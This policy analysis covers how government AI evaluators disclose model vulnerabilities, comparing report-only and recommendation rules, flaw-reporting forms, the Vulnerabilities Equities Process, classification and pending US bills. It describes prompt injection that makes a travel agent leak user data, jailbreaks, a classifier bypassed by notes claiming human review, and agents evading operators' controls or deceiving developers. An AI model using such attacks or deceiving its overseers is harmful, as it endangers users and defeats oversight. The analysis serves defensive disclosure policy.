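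Longpre and colleagues first compared 12 existing reporting systems, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, CISA and the CERT Coordination Center. The forms had between seven and 53 fields. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports, nine allowed public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organisations. Only two asked whether the finder had already published the flaw or was about to, although recipients said they needed this information to decide what to deal with first. They also found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, announced in 2025 that its members had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities and threats, but outsiders can't see how much they exchange.

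The FLARE-AI form begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Anyone who answers yes to the last question gets directions to the proper authorities instead of the rest of the form, because even holding the evidence may be illegal. The other two answers determine which questions follow. Only six fields are required, though a detailed report can fill about 30.

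The system then produces a report in a standard format that other computer systems can read. The finder can download it without sending it to anyone, or select recipients from dozens of developers, security agencies and databases and send it to them all at once. FLARE-AI does not keep a central store of reports, which would be a valuable target for anyone looking for unfixed flaws.

The FLARE-AI team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Security researchers among them used prototypes to report real flaws they had found earlier. The team changed the form after they complained about unclear terms and questions with no "unknown" option. Several organisations that would receive reports have promised to connect their systems to it. Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes, so the case for it still rests on the problems in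 the existing systems.

CAISI already has contacts at the largest developers, so a system like FLARE-AI would be more useful for reaching small developers and the many companies that build on other people's models. But each additional recipient raises the risk of a leak. If each had an independent 2% chance of leaking an attack before the fixes were ready, the chance of at least one leak would be about 6% with three recipients and 33% with 20. If only three of the 20 were known to be vulnerable, an evaluator allowed to recommend fixes could send the attack to those three and only the recommended fix to the other 17.

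### The two rules at each step

The table compares what an evaluator could do with a model vulnerability under each rule.

| Step | Report-only rule | Recommendations allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Private report | Describe the attack, the test conditions and the success rate | Add possible remedies |
| Start of the deadline | When the developer receives a report it can reproduce | The same |
| Interim advice to users | Leave it to the developer or another agency | Write it |
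| Deciding what counts as fixed | Publish the new success rate | Also say what rate would be acceptable |
| Public notice | Describe the weakness | Describe the weakness, the remedy or both |
| Notice to other developers | Share the finding or nothing | Share the remedy without the attack |

The disclosure period should start when the evaluator finds the vulnerability, even if it intends to recommend a remedy later. If the period started when the evaluator made its recommendation, three weeks spent comparing remedies would leave users exposed for three more weeks. For an unreleased model, the launch is the natural deadline because there are no customers to harm before then. When several developers have the same weakness, they need a common publication date, and the slowest to fix it will want a later one.

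A report-only rule is hardest to defend when users need interim advice. Suppose the travel company needs three weeks to add a confirmation step. Until then, users could protect themselves by disconnecting their mailboxes from the agent. An evaluator under a strict rule could announce that web pages can make the agent leak private data, but couldn't tell anyone to disconnect a mailbox. The company could give that advice, but it has a commercial reason not to tell customers to switch off a feature they pay for. CISA could also give it, if the evaluator is allowed to share the finding with CISA.

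A report-only rule could include an exception for advice to users. The main argument for the rule is that officials should not design companies' products, and telling people how to use a product safely is not designing it. Developers might still object, because advice to disconnect the mailbox could cost the travel company more than a recommendation to add a confirmation step.

What counts as fixed matters more when it determines what evaluators can publish. If a developer cuts an attack's success rate from 30% to 3%, a persistent attacker will probably still succeed, so publishing the exact wording would be dangerous. An evaluator could retest the attack, publish its type and the success rates before and after the fix, and keep the wording private for as long as the attack works. Software researchers often publish a working demonstration after a patch, but AI evaluators may rarely be able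 to do so safely.

### Publishing a remedy without the attack

Some remedies reveal very little. Advice that every AI agent should ask before sending data to a new address would reveal only that some agents don't ask, which attackers probably know already. Other remedies reveal the attack itself. A public recommendation that Anthropic's early classifiers ignore notes claiming human review, for example, would have shown attackers exactly what to write.

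The government can turn what it learns in private tests into public advice without naming any company's weakness, and combining lessons from several tests makes a remedy harder to trace to one company. In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that get around their operators' controls during training or testing. They include watching for unexpected activity and confirming that an agent is contained before it resumes work. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the practices draw partly on CAISI's experience of testing frontier models and their safeguards.

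General advice is somewhat less effective because nobody has to admit that it applies to them. A developer told that its own agent leaks data in 14 of 50 trials is more likely to act than one that reads a list of good practices. The evaluator could first publish a remedy without describing the attack, then release more details once the most exposed companies have fixed their products.

### Telling rival developers

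An evaluator that finds a weakness in one company's model will often want to warn that company's competitors. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal a company's confidential business information without legal authority. A working jailbreak that CAISI's staff wrote themselves may not be the company's secret, but it could reveal how the company's safety monitors work if staff developed it by reading those monitors' reasoning.

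CAISI could often avoid this problem by running the same attack on the competitors' models. If the attack worked on models from three developers that have agreements with CAISI, the center could give each developer a finding about its own product. A report-only rule would allow this. CAISI would still have to make sure the attack it handed over contained no confidential details from the first company.

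Small developers without an agreement would miss out on such tests, so a general recommendation may be the only warning that an evaluator can safely give them. A developer could also agree in advance that CAISI may pass on remedies to others as long as it removes the developer's name and design details. Most developers would have some reason to agree, because each would learn from the others' failures. But a company that invests more in safeguards than its competitors might feel that it was doing their research for them.

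### The halt to CAISI's publications

In June 2026, the Trump administration halted public reports on CAISI's model reviews, according to a Wall Street Journal account summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Transformer reported that the testing continued. A month earlier, the Commerce Department had removed details of CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website without explanation.

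Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked the White House on 30 June to let CAISI publish again where possible. In his letter (reproduced in Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026), he argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's published work on vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's models had helped developers and businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. Both benefits come from findings alone, so an evaluator under a report-only rule could provide them if it were free to publish.

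The halt has been partial. CAISI published the Kimi K3 assessment with the UK institute in July and helped write the incident practices in October. An Associated Press article of 8 November, which also appeared as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), still described the center as having stopped publishing its research and said Congress had begun asking in August why the reports had stopped. On 24 November, the center requested public comment on a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

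These exceptions are an assessment of a Chinese model and general guidance for the whole industry. They suggest that the restriction applies mainly to assessments of American companies' models, although the administration has not explained its scope. CAISI can presumably still report weaknesses to the developers privately. But it can no longer pressure a slow developer by setting a publication date, and customers can't use its results to compare American models.

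A ban on publication would let CAISI recommend a confirmation step to the travel company but would stop it from telling the company's customers about the leak. Under a report-only rule, CAISI could tell the customers but couldn't recommend the confirmation step to anyone. If both applied, the company would receive a private finding with no advice and would face no outside pressure to act on it.

### What Congress would change

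H.R. 9333, the AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, would create a voluntary national system for reporting flaws. Under the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), NIST would consult CISA and bring together companies, researchers and others to agree on definitions and on ways to rank flaws by severity. NIST would also develop a national database, or adapt an existing one, and could let a university or research institution run it. The bill's definition of a flaw matches FLARE-AI's almost word for word.

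The participants would also develop norms for when to disclose flaws publicly. Those norms could eventually answer many of the questions about deadlines, but the bill itself sets none and does not require anyone to report or fix anything. The bill would support methods for deciding which flaws to fix first, and it neither requires nor forbids advice on how to fix them. NIST would have three years to report the results to Congress.

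The bill doesn't protect people from lawsuits for reporting flaws. disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) notes that NIST's draft guidance on misuse risks already recommends that developers publish a disclosure policy and promise not to take action against outside safety researchers who act in good faith. The guidance is voluntary. A government evaluator working under an agreement needs such a promise much less than an independent researcher does.

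The FRONTIER Act, the US House of Representatives bill that would license private verifiers, has compulsory reports but covers far fewer events. A developer would have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident" to the Commerce Department. The term covers four things:

- someone gaining unauthorised access to a model's weights, or altering or stealing them
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model
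- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke this

If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency.

A vulnerability alone is not on the list, so a developer would not have to report a universal jailbreak found by an evaluator unless one of the listed events had also happened. The hotel-page leak would not count either. Leaving vulnerabilities out is reasonable for a rule with a 72-hour deadline, because evaluators find jailbreaks in almost every model and officials could receive more reports than they can handle. But the incident system would then mostly record failures after they had happened.

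The public would learn little from these reports. The Commerce Department would keep them confidential and, starting by January 2028, give Congress and the president an annual summary without company names. Members of the public could submit reports too, but officials would not have to review them. California has had a similar channel open to the public since January 2026. The FRONTIER Act would also make developers publish their catastrophic-risk assessment results when they release a new model. A serious finding might appear there, but developers could redact details to protect security or trade secrets. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and add rules on containing models.

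H.R. 9363, which would write CAISI into law, deals most directly with publication. Under the substitute text in the U.S. House, the director "may" publish evaluations "as the Director determines appropriate", following NIST's internal review procedures where practicable. Information a developer shared with CAISI could not become public without the developer's consent. CAISI could share information with similar bodies in friendly countries, such as the UK institute.

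The consent clause would give developers considerable control over what the center publishes about unreleased models. A success rate the center measured is arguably its own information, but the developer supplied the model and could argue that the rate reveals something about it. A general recommendation to make agents ask before sending data would be easier to publish, because it need not contain anything the developer shared. If the center downloaded an open-weight model, the developer would usually have nothing to consent to. The clause would therefore make it easier to publish weaknesses in Chinese open-weight models than in unreleased American ones. The center's publications since June have followed much the same pattern.

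The word "may" also means the bill would not have prevented the June halt, since a director under White House pressure could decide that publication was not appropriate. Congress could instead require the center to publish a summary of each evaluation within a fixed time, perhaps 90 days after the developer receives the findings, unless the director explains the delay to Congress in writing. The summary could leave out the attack and the developer's confidential information, and include advice for users if they still needed to protect themselves.

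## How security agencies handle findings

Most findings are unclassified, so an evaluator can send them directly to the developer. But some contain weapons information or reveal what an intelligence agency knows, and others describe a flaw that an intelligence agency would like to exploit. In those cases, security officials decide how much to tell the developer, even if evaluators are allowed to recommend fixes.

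### Who may see a finding and who may pass it on

Suppose CAISI gets an American model to write working attack code for a controller used in power stations. The code exploits a flaw that nobody has reported. Meanwhile, the NSA has learned from intercepted messages that a foreign hacking group is trying the same jailbreak. Each part of this finding takes a different route:

- The model's developer needs the jailbreak. CAISI's staff wrote it and it is probably unclassified, so they can hand it over under their agreement.
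- The controller's maker needs to know about the flaw. CAISI would normally send it to CISA, the cybersecurity agency, but an intelligence agency might want to keep it secret.
- The developer would also benefit from knowing about the hackers, because they make the repair urgent. That information is classified, and the NSA controls its release.

Executive Order 13526 has governed most classification since 2010. Officials may classify information only if the government owns, produces or controls it and its release could be expected to damage national security. The Commerce Secretary can classify information up to Secret, the middle of three levels. CAISI's staff can't remove the NSA's markings when they reuse NSA material in a report.

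Nuclear weapons fall under a stricter law, the Atomic Energy Act, which makes data on their design secret from the moment someone creates it. The government has long applied this to private work too, though the courts have never settled whether it can. An AI model's answer about weapon design might therefore be secret before any official has read it.

The classified hacking tests under the June 2026 executive order produce another kind of classified finding. Agencies share the results with developers "as appropriate", according to the text in the Federal Register. The order gives developers no right to learn why their models crossed the threshold for government review.

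To receive classified information, a person needs a security clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. A company needs a separate clearance for any building where it stores the material. Even a cleared engineer can't put the information in an ordinary bug report or explain it to an uncleared colleague who maintains the filter. Many AI engineers are foreign citizens, who generally can't get an American clearance.

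Agencies often get around this by writing a less classified version of a report. In the example, the NSA could authorise a message saying only that attackers are using the jailbreak and the developer should block it today. The developer could act on that without learning whose messages the NSA had read. In an emergency, an agency head may also give classified information to uncleared people when necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life.

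### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The flaw in the power-station controller might go through an equities review, in which a government decides whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for intelligence or military use. The U.S. government's version is the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose public charter is *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017).

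Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, argued in a White House post accompanying the charter that agencies need to keep some flaws secret to act against very capable opponents who might otherwise go unnoticed. But other people may find or steal a flaw that the government keeps secret. The NSA reportedly used one Windows flaw for more than five years before it warned Microsoft in 2017. Someone had stolen the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw, and hackers then used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals.

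A flaw enters the process if it is newly discovered and not publicly known. The review then has up to five steps:

1. The agency that knows of the flaw reports it to the NSA, which administers the process, and recommends disclosing or keeping it.
2. The NSA notifies the other agencies within one business day, and they have five business days to object.
3. If one objects, the agencies have seven business days to try to agree.
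4. If they can't, the Equities Review Board decides, by majority vote if necessary. An agency that loses can take the dispute to the National Security Council.
5. If the decision is to disclose, the government tells the vendor, within seven business days where possible. If the decision is to keep the flaw, the board looks at it again every year.

The board has ten members: the White House budget office, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the CIA, and the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice, State and the Treasury. Commerce, CAISI's parent department, therefore has a vote. The NSA takes part as a component of the Defense Department.

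The board weighs four kinds of interest. For defence, it asks how many people use the affected product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether the vendor would fix it and users would install the fix. It also considers the flaw's value for intelligence and law enforcement, the commercial damage if people learned that the government had kept it secret, and the effect on relations with other countries.

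The default is to disclose a flaw unless the government has a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it. The charter also has exceptions, some of which are in a classified annex. Agreements with private companies or foreign governments can limit what agencies disclose. Flaws that security researchers or incident responders already intend to disclose quickly don't need a review.

The board can also choose an option between disclosure and silence, such as advising certain organisations on how to protect themselves without revealing the flaw. In the power-station case, it might advise operators to disconnect the controller from the internet without explaining why. This is the opposite of a report-only rule, because the recipients get the remedy without the finding.

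The process has little basis in law. Andi Wilson, an analyst at the think tank New America, warned in FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) that any administration could change it "with the stroke of a pen". Congress has since required annual reports but has not written the process into law. According to the first public figures, agencies disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, including ten first reviewed in earlier years. The figures did not include the number of flaws the agencies kept secret.

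### Whether a model vulnerability qualifies

The charter defines a vulnerability as a weakness in an information system or its components that someone could exploit, or that could affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. The travel agent's leak easily fits this definition, because a web page can expose the private data of the agent's user.

A jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to make a weapon is harder to classify. Someone can exploit it, but it doesn't expose or damage the developer's information. The charter also excludes the misuse of a product's available features, and an official could argue that a jailbreak is that kind of misuse. A dangerous capability falls outside the process because it isn't a weakness in the system.

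The law that CISA works under fits jailbreaks less well. According to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, a security vulnerability is any attribute of hardware, software, process or procedure that could help "defeat" a security control. A model's refusal to discuss nerve agents is a kind of control, but it protects other people, while the law defines a security control as something that protects an information system or its information.

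Most of CAISI's findings about American models can probably skip the equities review even if they fit the definition, because CAISI intends to report them quickly and has agreements with the developers. The review would be too slow for these findings. OpenAI fixed the ChatGPT Agent attack within one business day of hearing about it, while agencies in an equities review have five business days just to object.

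If the NSA found a weakness in an American model during its own classified tests, it would have strong reasons to tell the developer. Millions of Americans use these models, and the developer can usually repair a model for all its users at once. But foreign officials and hackers use American models too, so the NSA might see some value in keeping the weakness secret.

The charter also covers foreign products. Suppose CAISI finds that hidden text can make agents built on a Chinese open-weight model leak their users' files. If a foreign ministry uses such an agent, the NSA might want to exploit the weakness. American companies may run the same model, and the developer can't repair the copies they have downloaded. A public warning would protect these companies better than a private report to the developer, but it would also alert the ministry.

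CAISI's 2025 comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones partly avoided this problem. It publicly reported how often agents running on the models followed malicious instructions, which gave users enough information to reconsider the product. An intelligence agency could still have kept a particular attack secret. There is no public record of any model vulnerability going through the equities process, so how the board would treat one is a guess.

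### Britain and China

GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, published its own equities process in 2018. A panel of technical experts from the intelligence agencies considers each flaw first. If they can't agree to disclose it, the case goes to a board, whose chair usually comes from the National Cyber Security Centre, the defensive part of GCHQ. The board asks whether anyone could fix the flaw, how much intelligence agencies need it, and how much harm it could do to British users.

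As in the United States, the default is to disclose, and officials review any flaw they keep secret at least once a year. An independent, judge-led body that oversees surveillance can inspect their decisions. The process does not cover products whose makers no longer support them, because nobody would issue a patch. Old copies of an open-weight model also tend to go unpatched.

The UK AI Security Institute is not part of GCHQ, so it can report a jailbreak to a developer without going through this process. A finding would presumably enter the process only if the institute shared it with GCHQ. The institute would have good reason to share its most serious findings, since GCHQ may know whether anyone is already using the same techniques.

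Since September 2021, China has required providers of hardware and software products to report vulnerabilities to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about them. In a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that the ministry's system shares reports with organisations that include a branch of China's main civilian intelligence agency. The rule does not establish a review in which defensive agencies can argue against using a vulnerability.

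Researchers in China are not allowed to disclose unpublished flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's provider. They could therefore report a jailbreak to OpenAI but not to CAISI. The rule that restricts disclosure also requires them, when they publish a flaw, to publish a fix or protective measures at the same time.

China has punished at least one company for reporting a vulnerability to the software's maintainer before the government. An engineer at Alibaba Cloud found the Log4Shell vulnerability in 2021 and reported it to the American foundation that maintains the affected software, Log4j. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology then suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry too.

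The Chinese rule affects what American evaluators should tell Chinese developers. If an AI model counts as a software product, which is likely but untested, Moonshot would have two days to tell the Chinese government about any vulnerability that CAISI reported in Kimi K3. Chinese intelligence could then use the report to attack American models with the same weakness. CAISI would do better to test American models for the weakness and warn their developers before telling Moonshot.

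### How a remedy can reveal a secret

A fix can reveal classified information even without an explanation. Suppose a model gives eight answers to a question about nuclear weapon design, and one of them is right. If officials tell the developer to block only the fifth answer, they reveal that it is the right one. Any user of the model could learn the same thing by noticing which answer disappears.

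Officials could hide the right answer among wrong ones. If they ask the developer to block four of the eight possible answers, someone guessing has a one-in-four chance of picking the right one, instead of one in eight. If they ask it to block all eight, they reveal nothing about which is right. But a broader filter blocks more harmless questions from students and engineers, so protecting the secret makes the model less useful.

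The Energy Department tells people with clearances not to comment on the accuracy of published material about classified nuclear subjects, because a comment can confirm classified information and even a denial can narrow the possibilities.

Allowing evaluators to report findings but not recommend fixes does not keep sensitive information from the developer. If an evaluator reports that a particular answer is dangerous, or provides a score for each answer, the developer learns as much as it would from being told to block that answer. A recommendation to block the whole topic reveals less than a detailed finding. Officials therefore need to control how specific they are in both findings and recommendations.

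### The nuclear-content classifier

The best example of officials helping to build a safeguard without revealing secrets is the nuclear classifier that Anthropic developed with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department. Anthropic had begun using it on a limited share of Claude's traffic by August 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

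NNSA staff began the work in April 2024 by red-teaming Claude models in a secure environment for a year. They then wrote a list of signs that a conversation might be about developing a weapon rather than about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic reports that the NNSA prepared the list at a classification level that let the agency share it with the company. Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier.

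The NNSA and Anthropic also had to test the classifier without exchanging secrets. The NNSA could not give Anthropic its classified knowledge, and Anthropic did not want to give the NNSA its users' conversations. Anthropic instead used example prompts from the NNSA to generate more than 300 artificial ones, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of*. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked them against the correct labels. Anthropic then improved the classifier and repeated the process.

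In the preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons prompts, wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were about weapons. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. Even with no false alarms among those 80, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 4%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, the classifier would wrongly flag a very large number of people in real traffic.

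In real use, the classifier raised some false alarms by flagging conversations about events in the Middle East that had put nuclear weapons in the news. Anthropic corrected these with another tool, which has more context because it summarises several flagged conversations together. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. That test was more realistic than the artificial prompts, but Anthropic published no detection rate for it.

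Besides reporting a weakness in Claude, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of what to look for and helped check the resulting filter. Anthropic chose how to build the filter and what to do with flagged conversations. A strict report-only rule would probably have forbidden the NNSA from sharing its list. Without the list, Anthropic could have blocked nearly everything about nuclear technology, including coursework, or guessed which conversations were dangerous.

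This arrangement may be hard to copy for other dangers. The NNSA has decades of practice deciding what it can say about nuclear weapons, and few people have a legitimate reason to ask an AI model how to build one. Many more people have legitimate reasons to ask about biology and hacking, and harmful requests in those fields look more like harmless ones. Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could work with the NNSA too.

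### Advice that the developer cannot check

A developer that receives a remedy without the reasons for it can measure the remedy's drawbacks but not how well it works. Anthropic could see that the nuclear classifier flagged people discussing the news, but it could not independently judge whether every sign on the NNSA's list was a good indicator of weapons work, or whether the list omitted an important one.

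The history of the encryption standard DES shows how hard it is to judge unexplained advice. In the 1970s, many outsiders suspected the NSA of weakening the new federal standard, because nobody would explain how its designers had chosen some of its tables. In 1994, Don Coppersmith, who had worked on DES at IBM, revealed that the tables protected it against a method of attack that academic researchers did not publish until around 1990. IBM had kept the method secret after talking to the NSA. The tables were sound, though critics were right that the keys were too short.

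The advice in the second case was probably malicious. In 2006, NIST approved a random number generator that the NSA had promoted. The following year, two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose certain constants in its design could have a secret way to predict its output. NIST withdrew the generator in 2014, after leaked documents suggested that the NSA had planted such a back door. NIST is CAISI's parent agency, so developers have a particular reason to be careful about security advice that CAISI passes on from the NSA.

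A report-only rule would protect developers from bad advice of this kind but also deny them good advice. If CAISI said only that a model gives dangerous answers about a classified subject, the developer would have neither an explanation nor a usable fix. Its cleared staff might learn more in a secure room, but they would still have to tell uncleared colleagues what to change.

CAISI could make unexplained advice easier to trust by testing it. If its cleared staff ran the attack before and after the fix, they could report, for example, that the attack's success rate fell from 30% to 2%, without explaining why the answers were dangerous. The agency that supplied the reasons could also state how confident it is and set a date to review the advice, so the developer would know when to ask whether a restriction is still necessary.

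### The NSA as tester and intelligence agency

The NSA collects intelligence by breaking into other people's networks, and the June order gives it a role in testing AI models. The government may have early access to the most capable models for up to 30 days.

This creates two conflicts. If the NSA finds a way to hijack an American company's agents, its intelligence staff may want to use it against foreign targets before the company fixes the vulnerability. And if the model is very good at finding software flaws, they may want to spend those 30 days using it to look for flaws in foreign systems. New flaws would normally go through the equities process, which the NSA administers.

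The order makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality and use. These could include a ban on using the models for intelligence work, but outsiders cannot check because the framework is still secret.

There are good reasons to involve the NSA anyway. Few other agencies have as many skilled hackers, and its intelligence work can improve its defensive advice because it may reveal which techniques foreign attackers are using. In 2013, President Obama's surveillance review group recommended moving the NSA's defensive arm to a separate agency. The NSA instead combined its offensive and defensive staff in 2016, partly so that they could learn from each other.

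Report-only rules don't address this conflict, because the danger is that the NSA will keep a finding to itself. A more useful rule would require the NSA to tell American developers about any vulnerability in their models within a few days, unless the full Equities Review Board voted for a delay. The NSA could also separate the staff who test unreleased models from those who conduct intelligence operations. Both protections would matter more under the American AI Security Act, since developers could no longer refuse the NSA access.

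### Limits on sharing between agencies

S. 3952, the U.S. Senate bill that would give CAISI a blue-teaming role, would protect developers from this kind of use by restricting what CAISI can share. Only CAISI and the company could access confidential material that the company voluntarily provided, and the company would decide what counts as confidential. CAISI could give other agencies only combined information that does not identify its source.

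This would make companies more willing to share details of their safeguards, but it could stop CAISI from getting help. Suppose a jailbroken model produces what looks like a design for part of a nuclear weapon. CAISI might need the NNSA to say whether the design would work, but the company could argue that the design is confidential because its model produced it. If the company refused to let the NNSA see it, CAISI could not reliably judge how serious the jailbreak was, let alone recommend a fix.

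The center could try to describe the problem without naming the company, but information from one test isn't combined with other data. The NNSA might also need the exact answer, because a small error could make a weapon design useless.

The Future of Life Institute objected to similar wording in a 2024 version of the bill. It wanted an exception for information that serves national security, so that the evaluator could share it with agencies such as the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security. It also asked Congress to specify that removing identifying information means removing information about users. Otherwise, the evaluator might have to leave out a model's name and version, which other agencies need.

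The current bill includes neither change. Its joint testing programme with the Energy Department could use classified facilities at the national laboratories, but confidential material from companies could go only to NIST. Read literally, this restriction would keep the laboratories from seeing material they need for their own tests.

A broad national security exception, however, might lead companies to share less with CAISI. The Defense Department includes the NSA, so details that a company shared to get advice on its safeguards could reach staff whose job is to break into computers. A narrower exception could let CAISI consult named experts about a severe danger, forbid them to use the material for intelligence or regulation, and require CAISI to tell the company afterwards. This would cover the weapon design without giving every security agency access to CAISI's files.

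### Gold Eagle

The June order also called for Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, including the growing number that AI models find. The White House launched it on 14 July, 12 days after the order's deadline. Gold Eagle would suit the flaw in the power-station controller, but not the jailbreak that led CAISI to that flaw, because the order covers software flaws and does not mention weaknesses in AI models.

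The White House's Gold Eagle initiative is meant to stop organisations from duplicating work on the same flaws. In *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, Gold (2026) quotes a senior official who described a team of government and industry engineers that would "triage, prioritize and fix" vulnerabilities. But Gold Eagle can't order a company to fix anything, as SC Media points out in *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

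The White House announced that Gold Eagle was already receiving and ranking vulnerabilities when it launched, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*. On 14 August, CISA and the Treasury released software that checks incoming reports and removes duplicates. Jamison (2026) explains in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* that reports that qualify become cases in CISA's existing disclosure system. The government has not published how many flaws Gold Eagle has helped to fix, so it is hard to say whether the clearinghouse has sped up repairs.

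Experts interviewed by Geller (2026) in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* thought the government had promised too much, but that Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first. That alone would be valuable, because no organisation can realistically investigate and repair every flaw, as the September legal alert *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing* notes. Hurried patches can also cause damage. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* links a string of outages in November to patches for flaws that AI had found. It also reports that Sean Cairncross, the official who had carried out the June order, was replaced.

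Shane Barney, a former government security official, suggested in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that the fear of liability may be strongest when a flaw has no patch yet. Mondaq's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative For Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* adds that the Gold Eagle announcement did not explain how long participants would keep findings to themselves, or whether a software company could warn its customers.

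The NSA's part in the clearinghouse gives companies another reason to hesitate, since they might be telling an intelligence agency about a newly discovered flaw. Gold Eagle relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, according to The Record. That law offers some protection because it lets agencies use shared information to defend computer systems, respond to certain serious threats and investigate some crimes, but not to break into foreign networks. However, it is due to expire in December.

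Gold Eagle is supposed to tell its participants about flaws and advise them on repairs. If CAISI sent it the power-station flaw, the clearinghouse could tell operators to take the controller offline until its maker had a patch. Under a report-only rule, CAISI could not give the AI developer similar advice about the jailbreak, even though both findings came from the same test.
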